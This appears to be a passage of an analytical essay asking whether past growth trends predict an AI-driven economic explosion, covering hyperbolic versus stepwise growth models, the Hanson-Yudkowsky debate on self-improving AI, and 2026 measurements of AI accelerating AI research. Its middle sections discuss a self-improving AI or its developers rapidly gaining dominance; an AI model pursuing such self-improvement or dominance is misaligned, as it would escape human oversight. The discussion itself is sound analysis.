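The equations assume that people reinvest output and spread new techniques instantly, which is a reasonable approximation when growth is 1 percent a year but not when it is 1 percent an hour. Correcting this would keep output finite but still allow it to become enormous. The model also fixes the shares of output that people invest, although they would surely change their behaviour if the economy exploded. Finally, production uses up energy and materials, and the flow of usable energy from the Sun and the Earth's interior is limited.

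To test the effect of the last omission, he took a simulated economy that explodes around 1800 and made production deplete natural resources. Output still shot up, but then resources plunged and output fell to zero. So equations with the same accelerating feedback can end in a boom or a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than it appears from two centuries of steady growth. He considers AI the most plausible cause of an explosion, because machines that could plan and invent would add to the supply of ideas even if the human population stopped growing.

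In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he adds that giving his model even a tiny weight makes the expected size of the future economy infinite. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no independent reason to take the model seriously, because any forecast that includes an infinity would have the same effect. The physical limits he describes would also remove the infinity.

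### One curve or several steps

On the same kind of data, Hanson's sum of exponentials had an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for his best hyperbola. Roodman objects that the sum of exponentials has extra parameters and that the errors are unspecified. These objections reduce the advantage of the stepwise fit but don't reverse it, because the errors of Roodman's own model come in runs, as one would expect if growth had sped up in steps. He grants in the same comments that the accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

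AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the De Long figures that Hanson relied on and finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. The same series can therefore look like one process or several, depending on which formula an analyst fits to it.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the early data can't support the smooth curve. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a single change of regime fits the data at least as well.

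Kremer's own numbers illustrate the weakness. In his series, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600, so the growth rate seems to have roughly doubled long before industrialization. But this result depends on his figure of 170 million people in 1 CE. With 255 million, the two rates would be 0.042 and 0.047 percent. With 340 million, they would be 0.044 and 0.029 percent, so growth would have slowed. Published estimates for 1 CE go up to 400 million.

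Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends the continuous view, conceded this point in his reply. He thinks it removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but doesn't affect the rest. Roodman rightly objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above zero leads to a singularity, and Garfinkel accepted the correction. But when Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population before 1700, the plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes exponential growth (B = 0) and nearly reaches Roodman's estimate, so the early figures are too imprecise to distinguish the two.

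Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to count evidence. If growth tends to speed up once every few doublings, each doubling is a separate chance to observe a speed-up. World population has doubled about four times since 1500 and about seven times in the 11,500 years before that, so the modern period supplies almost 40 percent of the evidence. If growth is equally likely to speed up in any given year, the modern period supplies about 4 percent. Christiano prefers to count by doublings, which gives the well-measured acceleration after 1500 a lot of weight, while Garfinkel's regressions count by years.

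Garfinkel also favours a break for reasons that don't depend on the population series. The Industrial Revolution was very local. Britain produced a large share of the key inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. In the twentieth century, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for long periods, so institutions can hold growth far below what population would allow. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants and the animals that ate them, which put a soft ceiling on output per person.

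Kremer's model partly answers the first of these. A country can use ideas from everywhere it is in contact with, so Britain's small population isn't evidence against it. This explains how Britain could industrialise, but not why China, which belonged to the same connected Old World, did not.

Christiano suggests how a smooth process could produce an apparent jump. Suppose one region makes up 1 percent of the world economy and grows by 3 percent a year, while everywhere else grows by 0.1 percent. At first the world economy grows by 0.13 percent a year. After about 160 years the region makes up half of it, and world growth is 1.55 percent. The world rate has risen twelvefold, although neither part's growth rate has changed. This doesn't explain how the region came to grow by 3 percent, so there is still a break to account for, but in one region instead of the whole world.

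The economic historian Anton Howes, who joined the same discussion, describes the opposite case, in which many small steps add up to a smooth curve. A new technology such as the tractor brings large gains to its first users and smaller ones to later users, until everyone who can use it has it. Total growth looks exponential when such gains follow closely on one another and stagnant when they are far apart. The size of the industry also matters, since even a brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output when most people farmed.

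A single model can also show either continuous acceleration or a break, depending on whether one plots population or income. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) studies a model in which technology and population grow for thousands of years while living standards hardly change, and then consumption per person rises dramatically.

Neither account easily explains why modern growth has been so steady. If growth accelerates continuously, it should have kept speeding up in the richest countries. In Hanson's account, growth in the industrial mode should still be speeding up towards a doubling time of six years. Roodman finds the steadiness itself puzzling. In the United States, income per person kept growing at much the same pace even as population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. He knows of no theory that explains this as simply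 as the feedback between people and ideas explains acceleration.

Cold Takes calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth. That seems right for 1500 to about 1960, but the ambiguity deserves more emphasis for earlier centuries.

### A break around 1700

Yakovenko set out to re-examine von Foerster's curve with newer data and ended up with a break in it. He adds a term to the exponential equation:

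dN/dt = (N/T)·(1 + N/N_B).

While the population N is much smaller than N_B, the second term in the bracket hardly matters and growth is exponential. Once N is much larger than N_B, growth is hyperbolic. One equation can therefore describe a gradual change from slow, steady growth to accelerating growth.

He finds that from 10,000 to 3000 BCE the population grew roughly exponentially, with T at 2,800 years, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then gradually sped up, with N_B at 390 million people. If this equation still held, there would be about 800 million people today, and the population would not become infinite until 3130.

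The first curve fits the data only until about 1700. Fitting the later data requires the same equation with different constants, which produce a second curve that becomes infinite in 2030. The two curves cross in 1693, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. On this analysis, the curve that von Foerster and his co-authors extended over two thousand years describes only the last three centuries of growth.

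This is a change of regime in one of the report's four senses, a lasting change in how growth works. The continuous account was supposed to make such a change unnecessary. However, Yakovenko's figures before 1800 come from the historical database that draws on McEvedy and Jones, so some of the early exponential phase may only reflect their assumption of steady growth. He also gives no error margins for his dates, and two sets of parameters will always fit better than one.

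He attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing a nearly straight-line relationship between population and carbon dioxide in the air from 1700 to 2000. But 1693 is early for that, since England switched from land to coal mostly after 1760. Garfinkel attributes the surge in Europe and China before industry mostly to larger markets and new crops. If he is right, the break around 1700 was due in large part to a single event, the exchange of plants between the Americas and the Old World, and can't be used to predict when another break will come.

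For the years since 2000, Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak:

N = C/√((t_s − t)² + τ²).

Far from the date t_s, the formula gives the usual hyperbola. Near it, the constant τ, which he puts at 32 years, keeps the denominator above zero. He points out that something similar happens near a phase transition. In certain crystals, the response to an electric field rises towards infinity as the temperature approaches a critical value, and in some materials it levels off just before. The comparison is closer than most in this field because the formulas match. But the population formula replaces temperature, which controls the crystal's response, with the calendar date, which doesn't cause anything.

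The formula predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030. At 1 percent growth a year, the 2023 population of 8.06 billion would pass that maximum by 2026. The formula is also symmetrical, so it predicts, without using any information about births or deaths, that the population will fall as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062.

### Innovations that reset the clock

The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, working with colleagues on how cities change as they grow, have proposed a combination of the two accounts, in which growth follows an accelerating curve towards a finite-time singularity, but a major innovation changes the conditions and starts a new curve before growth reaches it. Scientific American's *How Life Arose on Earth* reports a talk in which West described this as a recurring pattern in history. The pace of life quickens until it reaches a breaking point, new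 technology or a new way of doing things brings some relief, and then the pace quickens again, faster than before. The transitions therefore come closer and closer together.

On a hyperbola with B = 1, the growth rate is 1 divided by the years remaining until the singularity. With 100 years left, growth is 1 percent a year, and 75 years later it reaches 4 percent. If an innovation then halves growth to 2 percent, the time remaining doubles from 25 years to 50. The next innovation is due when growth has quadrupled again, 37.5 years later, and the one after that follows in another 18.75 years. All the intervals, including the first 75 years, add up to 150 years. The innovations therefore postpone the singularity by only 50 years, and society would need infinitely many of them before the singularity arrived.

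If each innovation instead cut growth to a quarter, from 4 percent to 1 percent, it would restore the full 100 years, and one innovation every 75 years would be enough indefinitely. Resets must come ever faster only if each one restores less time than the last stretch of growth used up. Only historical evidence, not the equation, can show whether real innovations follow that pattern.

The three accounts differ most clearly in what they predict just after a transition. In Hanson's model, growth moves up to a faster rate and stays there. On a single smooth curve, growth shows no break. If each major innovation restarts the acceleration, growth should drop and then climb again. A historian could test this by choosing the major innovations by a fixed rule, before looking at any growth figures, and then comparing growth in the decades before and after each one. The data would have to be detailed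 enough to show a slowdown lasting a generation, which rules out world population before about 1800. English wage and population data are detailed enough, and they suggest that productivity growth rose around 1600 and again in the nineteenth century. They show no sign of a drop at either point, which is evidence against restarts, though only from one country.

The slowdown since the 1960s could be the kind of relief West describes. To make that a prediction, someone would need to name the innovation that caused the slowdown and say in advance when growth should pass its old peak. If the intervals are shrinking, this wait should be shorter than the previous one.

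## Past transitions as precedents for one caused by AI

A forecaster can also use the past without fitting a curve to it. The first premise of the argument from precedent is that abrupt transitions have happened before, and that an observer beforehand would have dismissed an accurate description of the next one as absurd. The second is that AI would change the process that produces new designs, as the earlier transitions did. The conclusion is that a jump of comparable size is likely, even if it sounds strange.

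Transitions have happened, but a lasting rise in the growth rate is well documented only for the transition to industry. The first replicators and the first humans were new kinds of organisation, but nobody has measured how fast anything like output grew before and after they appeared.

Observers probably would have been surprised by each transition, but they would also have dismissed many things that never happened. Suppose that in every century since 10,000 BCE, someone had predicted that the next hundred years would bring no new growth regime. If farming and industry are the only exceptions, the prediction would have been right about 118 times out of 120. World population has doubled about 11 times in that period, so a sceptic who made the prediction once per doubling would have been wrong about 2 times out of 11. That record is much worse, but it still doesn't make a transition likely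 at any given time.

Most of the dispute is about whether AI changes what earlier transitions changed. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, debated this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects would be enormous. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written program would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance at less than 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

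### The first replicator and the first brains

In "The First World Takeover", Yudkowsky describes the universe before life as having no cumulative search. A star that burned unusually long did not pass this trait on to other stars. Things were common only if they formed easily or lasted a long time.

With the first replicator, a pattern could also become common by being copied. Yudkowsky supposes that the replicator had a 1 in 10^30 chance of forming in a given place. If it then made ten billion copies, the chance of coming across the pattern rose to 1 in 10^20. He considers the errors in the copies more important than their number. Some errors produced better replicators, whose own errors produced better ones still. He calls any process that finds rare, effective designs in this way "optimization".

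Nothing in the previous nine billion years resembled the first replicator, so no one could have predicted it from a trend. An observer would have needed to understand the mechanism, and even then might have expected the replicator to fill its tidal pool and stop. Hanson replied that he had no important disagreement with this account, so their dispute was about what it implied for AI.

Yudkowsky's other precedent is the human brain. In his November 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, two observers who have never seen intelligence discuss the first humans. The Believer expects brains and language to produce complex machines within centuries, while evolution would need hundreds of thousands of years. The Skeptic answers that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without producing such machines, and that a hand axe is much cruder than a dividing cell. The Skeptic also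 expects chimpanzees to do 95 percent as well as humans, because they share 95 percent of their genome with them.

Even the Believer's boldest forecast is far too cautious. He predicts that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years.

One reader called the dialogue a brilliant parable about what is possible, but pointed out that it had no bearing on what is probable. The person who replied, evidently Yudkowsky, agreed that the analogy proves nothing and said its main purpose is to counter the habit of rejecting ideas because they sound absurd. The dialogue does that well, but Yudkowsky chose his two cases knowing how they turned out. He could equally have included a Believer who wrongly expected great things of beavers.

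### Why Yudkowsky expects AI to be different

Yudkowsky bases his own argument on what caused past transitions. In his view, new eras began with rare changes to the process that produces improvements. Usually that process stays mostly the same while its products improve. Evolution produced cats, but cats did not change how evolution works. Humans produced science, but science has left the structure of the human brain as it was. He allows a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed how evolution searches, and writing, which changed how people build on one another's ideas.

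An AI that could redesign itself would remove this separation, because each improvement would also improve its ability to make more. It would achieve little below some level of ability, just as a chimpanzee would if it tried to rewrite its own brain. Above that level, progress could become extremely fast.

One objection is that each further improvement might take much more effort than the last. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had turned early hominids into humans without needing exponentially more time for each step, but that is evidence about only one stretch of brain evolution. In human research, where economists can measure both effort and results, the effort has risen steeply. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while income per person in the leading economies has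 grown at a constant rate.

### Hanson's case for tested abstractions

Hanson replied in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that people always understand new things by ignoring some of their details, and that the right details to ignore depend on the question. For example, working out how hard a hammer hits requires knowing its length and the weight of its head, while deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm requires knowing whether it conducts electricity. Its colour is irrelevant to both questions but matters to someone who wants to hang it on a wall.

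Hanson wanted to study machine intelligence with the concepts economists use to study innovation and growth. He argued that thousands of researchers had tested these concepts over decades on systems whose capacity depends mainly on their knowledge. In those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar events, because each was a sudden increase in the growth rate. The next transition should then resemble them, and Hanson used this series to forecast a doubling time of weeks.

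Yudkowsky objected that putting farming and self-improving AI under one heading very nearly assumes the conclusion. He compared two ways to predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. Someone could note that other people who drank it died, or could know how the poison acts on nerves and muscles. The second way would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock before.

In "The Weak Inside View", Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses when to forecast from an understanding of causes and when to rely on similar past cases. Engineers could calculate the path of the first Moon rocket because they understood every part precisely. For an ordinary building project, past projects are a better guide than the builders' own plans, which are usually too optimistic. But when the causes change, he thinks both methods fail and leave only loose conclusions about the direction of change. His example is Moore's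 law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, so he thinks progress should speed up if minds a million times faster replaced them, though he does not claim to know by how much.

He is right that a trend can fail when its cause changes, but this also weakens his own precedents. If AI is so unlike earlier transitions that farming and industry are no guide to its speed, then neither is the first replicator. Hanson was less committed to his series than the argument might suggest, and gave a probability of a quarter to a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

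### Checking the theory against history

In "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory that the largest speed-ups come from new kinds of optimization. If the theory is right, the largest speed-ups should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Everything else should matter much less.

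In Hanson's reading, the record doesn't fit the theory. He lists five prominent events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, of which perhaps two belong in the theory's second tier and none in its first. Farming and industry are a bigger problem for the theory, because Hanson's growth rates rose about as much with each of them as with the first humans.

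He also doubts that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. A stronger objection, which he doesn't make, is that farming is several thousand years older than writing. Scientific thinking, similarly, had appeared in many times and places without causing an industrial revolution. He guesses that the decisive change was the formation of networks of specialists, which required a large and dense enough economy.

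Yudkowsky responded in "Observing Optimization" that growth in output or population is a poor measure of what he meant by optimization. Suppose a new type of wolf uses 10 percent more energy a day and hunts 20 percent better. It may replace the old type, but because prey is limited, there will then be fewer wolves, and a real improvement in design would look like a decline if measured by population. He suggested measuring how quickly new adaptations replace old ones instead.

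The wolf example is sound, and Hanson's test also relies on growth rates for early humans that depend on population guesses. But when Hanson asked what data Yudkowsky could connect his theory to, Yudkowsky answered only that rough predictions don't need as close a fit as precise ones. He also admitted that he had not thought of farming when considering major innovations. A theory of what drives the great transitions should address farming, so Hanson's position is stronger in this exchange. Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement could still be correct, but there is little historical evidence for it.

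### Who gains from a transition

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the question was whether those who start an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky said yes. The audience favored him by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and favored Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people took a side in the second vote, so the debate mainly made people less sure. Hanson thought the result probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually gain votes in debates.

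The argument from precedent tends to conflate the speed of a transition with how unequal its results are. Hanson accepted that the next transition could be extremely fast, but he thought its gains would spread, because the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely than those of earlier transitions. For example, our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, whereas people outside the first farming villages could copy the farmers.

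Hanson also gave the modern example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became extraordinarily productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

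Yudkowsky thought that comparing a computer mouse to an AI that improves its own mind missed the point. The first replicator had no partners to trade with, and chimpanzees could not adopt human ideas. Nor could a person install an AI's improved reasoning in a human brain. This is a good reason to expect humans to fall behind, but it doesn't show that one AI would improve faster than all the others. That depends on whether rival developers can copy the same improvements or find them independently.

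Chaisson, who measures complexity by energy flow, finds past transitions more reassuring. He argues in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* that they led to coexistence rather than dominance, and that humans and machines could likewise benefit each other. Older forms have often survived. Bacteria still flourish billions of years after complex cells appeared, and chimpanzees still exist.

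However, a group can survive and still lose almost all its influence. Chimpanzees live where humans leave them room, and hunter-gatherers now occupy a small part of the land they once had. The Neanderthals did not survive. Chaisson himself writes that evolution has few winners and mostly losers. One of his examples of coexistence, galaxies and the stars that form in them, involves no competition.

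### The argument from ignorance

Davidson makes a more modest version of the argument in a study for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He asks whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100, a rate that would double it in under three years. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, which suggests that growth could not become that fast. But over 10,000 years, the growth rate of world output has risen enormously.

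Even someone who trusts no explanation of these trends knows that growth has sped up before. Davidson argues that it would therefore be strange to rule out another increase, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to justify doing so. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI resembles a replicator.

The argument from past transitions is sound, but it gives no date and only a vague probability. In the series Davidson uses, growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took 6,400 years and the second about 500, roughly a thirteenth as long. If the next had also taken a thirteenth as long, growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s. It did not, so the simplest extrapolation from the record has already failed, although the record still makes another increase plausible.

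Uncertainty about the next change also means that it could be a slowdown. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible, because population growth is slowing and new ideas are becoming harder to find.

He leans towards taking explosive growth seriously because AI could restore the feedback between people and ideas. He dates the end of that feedback to about 1880, when higher output stopped leading to more people. If AI systems could replace researchers and other workers, the feedback would resume, since more output would pay for more AI systems. This is a better reason than Yudkowsky's to think that AI would change what earlier transitions changed, because the original feedback has some historical support.

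Most economists have not expected this. In the most recent detailed survey Davidson could find, every expert gave at least a 90 percent chance that annual growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent until 2100. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI, so it is weak evidence about what AI could do.

### AI progress in late 2026

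There is now some early evidence about the mechanism. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

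The growth rate changes little when other analysts rework the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed the easier range long ago, so this doesn't explain their recent progress.

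It is less clear how far the progress extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained their models hardest.

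Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 40-fold gap is only a little over five doublings, or a delay of about 19 months at METR's rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon is also growing much more slowly than such extrapolations predict. If so, the gap will widen.

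The most direct evidence of feedback comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR staff spent 11 weeks there and compared progress since October 2025 with that of the previous year and a half. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, its models were improving 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

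METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This bears on the question from 2011, because Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use what it has learned and is trying to prevent that.

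Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of AI progress if computing power kept growing at the same rate. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If each had contributed one unit a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require three units from algorithms.

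Better algorithms in turn require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speed-up of their own work at about 12 times.

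Cotra warns that such a speed-up could compound very quickly, and that a simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. In her calculation, however, a tenfold increase in work only doubles the pace. On the square-root rule, doubling the improvement of algorithms again would take four times as much work, and more if ideas become harder to find. The process accelerates only if better models multiply researchers' work faster than that. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year.

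The speed-up is less certain outside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Progress at Anthropic looks like a discontinuity in the sense used for earlier transitions, a departure from a measured trend. It is not yet clear that AI development as a whole has had one.

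### One fast sector and the world economy

A new growth mode has to show up in total output, and there is no sign of one yet. World output was growing by about 3 percent a year when Davidson wrote in 2021, and in October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast an ordinary 3.1 percent for 2026, though that forecast was made too early to capture any effect of this year's AI progress.

A sector can grow extremely fast without changing the total much. The revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Suppose that a sector starts at 0.1 percent of the world economy and that everything else grows by 3 percent a year. World growth would then be:

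| Year | Sector grows 3.2-fold a year | Sector grows 8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 43% |
| 4 | 9.3% | |

In the faster case, world growth still looks normal two years before it becomes explosive, so normal growth in 2026 is almost no evidence against a transition that has just begun.

But the table assumes that the sector keeps its pace while it grows from a thousandth of the economy to about a third, and that none of its growth comes at the expense of other sectors. Fast-growing sectors usually slow down long before that. The precedent of computing also suggests caution. By Chaisson's figures, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 100,000-fold between the mid-1970s and the early twenty-first century. Over the same period, income per person in the leading economies kept growing by about 2 percent a year.

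One reason is that cheap computation did not replace the other things an economy needs. If half the work of making a product became instantaneous and the other half took as long as before, output could at most double. If 90 percent became instantaneous, output could rise at most tenfold. An AI that speeds up programming but not construction, clinical trials or electricity supply would be limited in the same way. The feedback Davidson describes requires AI to replace human labour very widely.

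Earlier transitions took a long time to show up in total output. Farming began about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago, but in Davidson's series growth did not pass 0.03 percent a year until 5000 BCE, at least 2,000 years later. That date depends on a guess about the population at the time. The evidence for industry is firmer. England switched from land to coal mostly after 1760, but world growth did not pass 3 percent until shortly after 1900, about 140 years later. For most of that period, someone looking only at world output could have missed the largest economic change since farming.

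During the Industrial Revolution, Lancashire's cotton mills would have been better evidence of a transition than an estimate of world product, provided that their methods then spread to other industries. Similar evidence today would be rapid growth in output per worker, starting in one country or region, in industries that use AI but don't produce it. One good year would not be enough, since world output grew by about 6 percent in 2021 only because it was recovering from the pandemic. Five years of growth at that rate across many industries, with no slump beforehand, would be much harder to explain without a new growth mode.
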